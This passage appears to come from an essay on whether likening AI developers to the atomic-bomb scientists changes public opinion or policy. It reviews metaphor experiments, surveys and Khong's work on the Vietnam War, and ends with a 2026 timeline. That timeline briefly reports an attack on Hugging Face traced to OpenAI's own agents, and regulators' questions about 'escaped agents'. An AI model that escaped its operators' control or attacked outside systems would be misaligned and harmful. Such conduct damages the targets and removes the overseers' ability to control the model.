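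| Executive | Groves answered for cost and speed to the Secretary of War and the President | Performance, to the board; misleading investors, to shareholders and securities regulators; testimony, to the FTC and Congress | Starting a dangerous training run that breaks no law |
| Board | No close equivalent; the Interim Committee advised Stimson | Care of the company, to shareholders; a charity's purpose, to state attorneys general | Failing to restrain a chief executive whom staff and investors support |
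| Government | Spending and use of the bomb, to Congress and voters, mostly after the war | Weak or missing rules, to voters; misuse of its powers, to the courts | Secret dealings with AI companies |

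## Whether the comparison changes opinion or policy

People who liken AI developers to the atomic scientists usually want somebody to act, and they expect the comparison to help. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises an article in which Matthijs Maas argues that the metaphors policymakers choose could determine the shape of AI policy. Psychologists have tested similar claims for more than forty years, mostly with stories about wars and crime. They have found some effects, but other researchers could not always reproduce them.

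### Munich, Vietnam and the Gulf

In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich published an experiment in which students read about a small democracy threatened by a totalitarian neighbour and recommended what the United States should do, on a scale from leaving the country to its fate to sending troops. The essential facts were the same for everyone, but Gilovich added small reminders of past wars. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars, officials gave their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, and the president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt. In another, the refugees fled in small boats, the hall was named after Dean Rusk, Secretary of State during the Vietnam War, and the president came from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson.

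Students who read the version with echoes of the Second World War recommended a more forceful response, though the echoes had no bearing on whether force would work. When Gilovich asked how closely the crisis resembled each war, the two groups gave similar answers, so the students probably didn't realise what had influenced them. Altman shares a birthday with Oppenheimer, which is the same kind of irrelevant detail.

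Barbara Spellman and Keith Holyoak studied how people complete an analogy when given part of it. In January 1991, as American aircraft began bombing Iraq, they asked undergraduates to suppose that Saddam Hussein was Hitler and to say who everyone else was. In the results, published in 1992, students who matched George Bush with Roosevelt tended to match the United States with the United States of the Second World War, while those who matched him with Churchill tended to match it with Britain. In later experiments, the summary of the war that people had just read affected which set of roles they chose.

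This is a problem for anyone who uses the wartime comparison to call for restraint. A speaker may mention only the scientists who warned about the bomb, but listeners can extend the comparison to others in the war, including the enemy. In September 2026 an interviewer asked Kelly Loeffler, a member of President Trump's cabinet, whether the administration shared the fear that AI could end humanity within a decade. According to Nautilus, she replied that what the administration knew for now was that "we are in a race with China".

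### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and policy are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in a fictional city and asked what the city should do. In one experiment, the report described crime as either a "beast" or a "virus" ravaging the city, and was otherwise the same. About 71 per cent of those who read "beast" proposed tougher enforcement, compared with 54 per cent of those who read "virus". The "virus" readers more often wanted to address causes such as poverty. When asked what had influenced them, people cited the crime figures, which were the same in both versions. In a follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, the metaphor affected even readers who could not remember it.

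The metaphor affected which information people wanted to look up next when it came in the report's first sentence, but not when the same sentence came last. Perhaps people had already interpreted the rest of the report without it.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, tried to reproduce the result in four experiments in the Netherlands and the United States. They added a version of the report that called crime a "problem", and in two experiments they also asked for people's views beforehand. They found no effect of the metaphor. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement whichever word the report used. The first three experiments could have missed a small effect, so the researchers made the fourth large enough to detect one reliably, which they calculated would take at least 967 participants.

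Thibodeau and Boroditsky answered in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*. They repeated their work and found that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first studies of 2008 to 2011, but that the metaphors still had an influence. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as enforcement. The 2013 study counted neighbourhood watch and community outreach as enforcement, though many people would call them social reform.

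The dispute leaves open whether one word can change people's minds about policy. The finding about the "problem" version matters more for the wartime comparison. An article that likens AI to the atomic bomb also tells readers that AI is dangerous, and that information could change their views even without the comparison.

### What experiments on AI have found

No experiment published by December 2026 appears to test the wartime comparison itself. The closest is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it and found little sign that it does. To check that a single reading session could change people's views, the researchers also gave 97 Americans extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks. One passage warned that AI might soon "rival the immense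 power of nuclear weapons".

These readers came away with a lower opinion of AI's effect on society. The results were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they had not. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a ratio of about 37 to one. But the results on how much they blamed developers were about three times more probable if there had been no change.

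The nuclear comparison was one warning among many, so it shouldn't be credited with the first two results. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, which may explain some of that shift. The result on blame is hard to apply to the atomic scientists. In one of the situations people judged, a restaurant chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours. Someone might blame the restaurant for that but think quite differently about a researcher who builds something she believes could kill everyone.

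Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three larger experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Whatever they had read, people thought these harms were more likely than catastrophe. One experiment found weak evidence that people saw present harms as less serious after reading about extinction, but the next, larger experiment did not find this. These results offer some reassurance to people who share Jack Stilgoe's worry that talk of extinction is a distraction, although he was worried about governments and the experiments tested the public.

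Christopher Nolan hoped the story of Oppenheimer would stop people blaming an AI system as if it were a separate party. There is weak evidence that wording affects how much responsibility people assign to the company behind a system. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about a chatbot, "Dr. A.I.", whose medical advice put people in hospital. Half read a version that described the chatbot as the one acting, and the other half read one that presented it more as the company's tool. In the statistical model, the first group held the company less responsible. But their average rating of its responsibility was slightly higher, at 72 out of 100 against 69, so the result depends heavily on how the researchers analysed the data.

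Other research has left out the nuclear comparison. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes surveys of 7,867 American adults, but it mainly studied bias, and the metaphors it tried in early interviews included an amplifier, a credit score and a rigged game. LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff found stories about AI as persuasive to US state legislators as expert information. A senator might therefore pay as much attention to a good story about Szilard as to a technical briefing, though getting a legislator interested in AI does not by itself change a law.

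### An experiment that would test it

A proper test would give everyone the same plain account of what AI can do and what experts fear. Researchers would then assign people at random to one of five groups:

1. The first group reads nothing more.
2. The second reads a paragraph comparing the danger of AI with that of the atomic bomb, with no mention of scientists.
3. The third reads about the atomic scientists who warned against using the bomb.
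4. The fourth reads about the race to build it before Germany.
5. The fifth reads about the biologists who paused their own experiments in 1974.

The added paragraphs would need to be equally long and vivid. All participants would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe, say how much responsibility researchers, executives and governments bear, and give their views on government control, a government project and company reform. The three policies need separate questions because supporters of a treaty and supporters of a crash programme could both agree that the government should do more about AI.

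If the second and third groups answered alike, any effect would come from mentioning the bomb, and mentioning the scientists would add nothing. If only the third group expected more of AI researchers, that would support people who use the comparison to argue for special duties. A difference between the third and fourth groups would show that the effect depends on which part of the history a speaker tells. The fifth group's answers would show whether any story about scientists facing a danger has the same effect.

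To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support for a policy from 50 to 55 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 8,000 in all. They should also question the same people again a few weeks later, since an effect that lasts ten minutes will not change a vote. They should ask the fourth group who they think plays Germany's part today, because some might say China and others OpenAI.

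### What people wanted before July 2026

The comparison cannot be credited with opinions that people already held. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 per cent of American adults were more worried that government regulation of AI would not go far enough than that it would go too far. In the same survey, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

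*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, reports a survey that also gave people the case against regulation. Many found the argument about lost innovation reasonable, but majorities in both parties still supported five proposals then before Congress.

For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented AI policies in December 2025. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it put safety ahead of innovation. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones, but these differences were about a quarter as large. Preferences did not depend on whether people were on the left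 or the right.

The American respondents also preferred safety and government authority, so people who use the comparison to demand government control are asking for something many voters already want. An international authority had less support in China and the United States, where it would matter most. Chinese respondents preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. If the story of 1946 could change anyone's mind about AI policy, it would have the most room to do so on international control.

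All three surveys came before the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, so they are useful as a baseline but don't measure how opinion changed afterwards.

### Khong on Vietnam

A comparison can affect policy through public opinion, but it could also influence policymakers directly. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked why President Johnson fought in Vietnam the way he did. His advisers' options in 1965 ranged from withdrawing to bombing the North much harder. He chose to increase the bombing gradually and send large numbers of troops. Khong thought a wish to stop communism could not explain this choice by itself, because it fits several of the options.

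Khong thought the comparison with the Korean War could explain the Johnson administration's choices in Vietnam. As Johnson's officials remembered it, communists had invaded South Korea in 1950 and American troops had saved it, but China had entered the war when those troops came too close to its border. The officials saw this as a reason to send troops to South Vietnam, but also as a reason not to attack the North too hard. On Khong's account, leaders use a comparison to work out what kind of problem they have, how much is at stake and what to do. They then use it to judge whether a course of action would succeed, whether it is right and what could go wrong.

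Sceptics say that leaders decide first and then look for a comparison to win support for the decision. Khong answered that officials had relied on the comparison with Korea in secret meetings and memoranda as well as in speeches. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because an official may also use a comparison to persuade his colleagues. George Ball, one of the officials, pointed out in 1964 that South Vietnam lacked the stable government and United Nations support that South Korea had enjoyed. He preferred the comparison with France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu ten years earlier, but persuaded almost nobody.

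Khong's work suggests asking whether people used the wartime comparison in private before they decided, and whether it explains details of the decision that other motives don't. By these standards, the founding of OpenAI is the most promising example. Altman's 2015 proposal to Musk for a Manhattan Project for AI was private, came before OpenAI existed, and included a plan to gather a small group of the best people in one place, much as Oppenheimer had done. But Altman was trying to win Musk's support, so he may have chosen the comparison because he thought it would appeal to Musk.

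The US government's use of the comparison is weaker evidence that it changes policy. When Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2", his department was offering federal land for private data centres. An administration that wanted more data centres might have done that whatever it called the policy. The policy also differs from the real Manhattan Project, whose plants the government owned. Private records may one day show that the comparison had more influence than the public evidence suggests. Khong could read minutes of Johnson's meetings, but historians will have to wait for similar records on AI.

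### July to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, insiders warned of disaster, writers likened them to the atomic scientists, and governments acted. At first glance, the comparison seems to have influenced policy.

| Date | Kind of event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Incident | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, which OpenAI traced to its own agents four days later |
| 28 July | Letter | AI company employees asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible |
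| 2 August | Government | The EU gained powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models |
| 7 August | Press | Michael Posner likened the letter's signatories to the atomic scientists |
| 8 September | Resignation | Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic |
| Same week | Press | Nautilus wrote of AI scientists' "Oppenheimer moment" |
| Late September | Government | Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI |
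| 29 September | Government and companies | Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord |
| 8 October | Press | Peggy Noonan rejected the comparison between Altman and Oppenheimer |
| 26 October | Government | The Federal Trade Commission demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives |
| 6 November | Government | The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about escaped agents |
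| 16 November | Government | California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack |
| 3 December | Government and companies | The accord's signatories agreed on dates for carrying it out |

But this sequence of events doesn't show how much the comparison itself contributed. The attack on Hugging Face, which is the subject of California's lawsuit, would have alarmed officials without it. Coxon's warning reached far more people than any column about it did. Politicians also had their own reasons to take an interest, because congressional elections were due on 3 November. The comparison, the incident and the warnings all came within a few weeks, and every state and country heard about all of them, so there is no group that missed the comparison from which to judge what would have happened without it.

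In several cases, alarm about AI produced the comparison, which may then have added to the alarm. Posner was responding to the letter, and Nautilus to the resignation. A writer in The Nation noted that many people had drawn parallels with the bomb after weeks of warnings from AI companies' staff and executives. Prospect offers another explanation for the reaction to Coxon, that his posts were perhaps the "final straw" for people already uneasy about how fast AI was changing their lives. That is also hard to test without a poll that asked the public the same questions in June and again in October.

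Some of the government action had started long before. The EU set the timetable for its new powers in a 2024 law, and California and New York had passed their main laws on frontier AI by the end of 2025. The newer measures don't look much like those of the 1940s. No government took over a laboratory, as the US Army did in 1942, and none proposed putting the largest data centres under an international authority like the one in the 1946 plan. If officials had been reasoning from the Manhattan Project in the way Khong describes, their measures would probably have resembled those of the 1940s more closely.

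The comparison may still have had an effect that is hard to see. Hatz thinks nuclear history can make bold proposals respectable, and by November a member of Congress was calling for a ban on superintelligence. Someone who reads about the Baruch Plan may decide that a treaty is urgent, or that it is futile. The comparison discouraged the writer in The Nation, who found it hard to hold out much hope for AI after recalling what became of the plans of 1945.

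In October 2023, three months after *Oppenheimer* opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to report their largest training runs to the government. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had become more worried about AI after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI system. This is only an aide's anecdote, and Biden had already been meeting AI experts for months, but it is stronger evidence of a film influencing American AI policy than there is for *Oppenheimer*.

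### Restraint or speed

American officials who named the Manhattan Project as a model mostly wanted to speed up AI development. The congressional commission on China called for a race to general intelligence, and Wright wanted the United States to win an AI race. Trump's order on the Genesis Mission invoked the wartime project's urgency for scientific research. Others use the idea of a race without mentioning the bomb. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use arms-race language to resist regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not burden developers with European-style rules.

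Some public officials who have invoked nuclear technology when discussing AI have also supported new controls on it. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, the Republican Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out to be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. That September he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent body to license the most advanced models, but Congress did not adopt the plan. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke favourably in 2023 of an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In April 2024 Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called the rise of autonomous weapons "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation" and asked for international rules to keep humans in control of them.

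In these examples, the officials who wanted restraint had less power to act than those who wanted to build. Hawley was one senator among a hundred, Guterres could not bind any government, and Austria has no frontier AI company, while Wright and Trump could direct a department and its money. Their request was also easier to grant, because Congress and the companies were already willing to build. The pattern may not hold, since it rests on a handful of well-known remarks. Someone could check it by collecting every use of the comparison in congressional hearings and official speeches since 2023 and recording what each speaker asked for and whether they had asked for it before.
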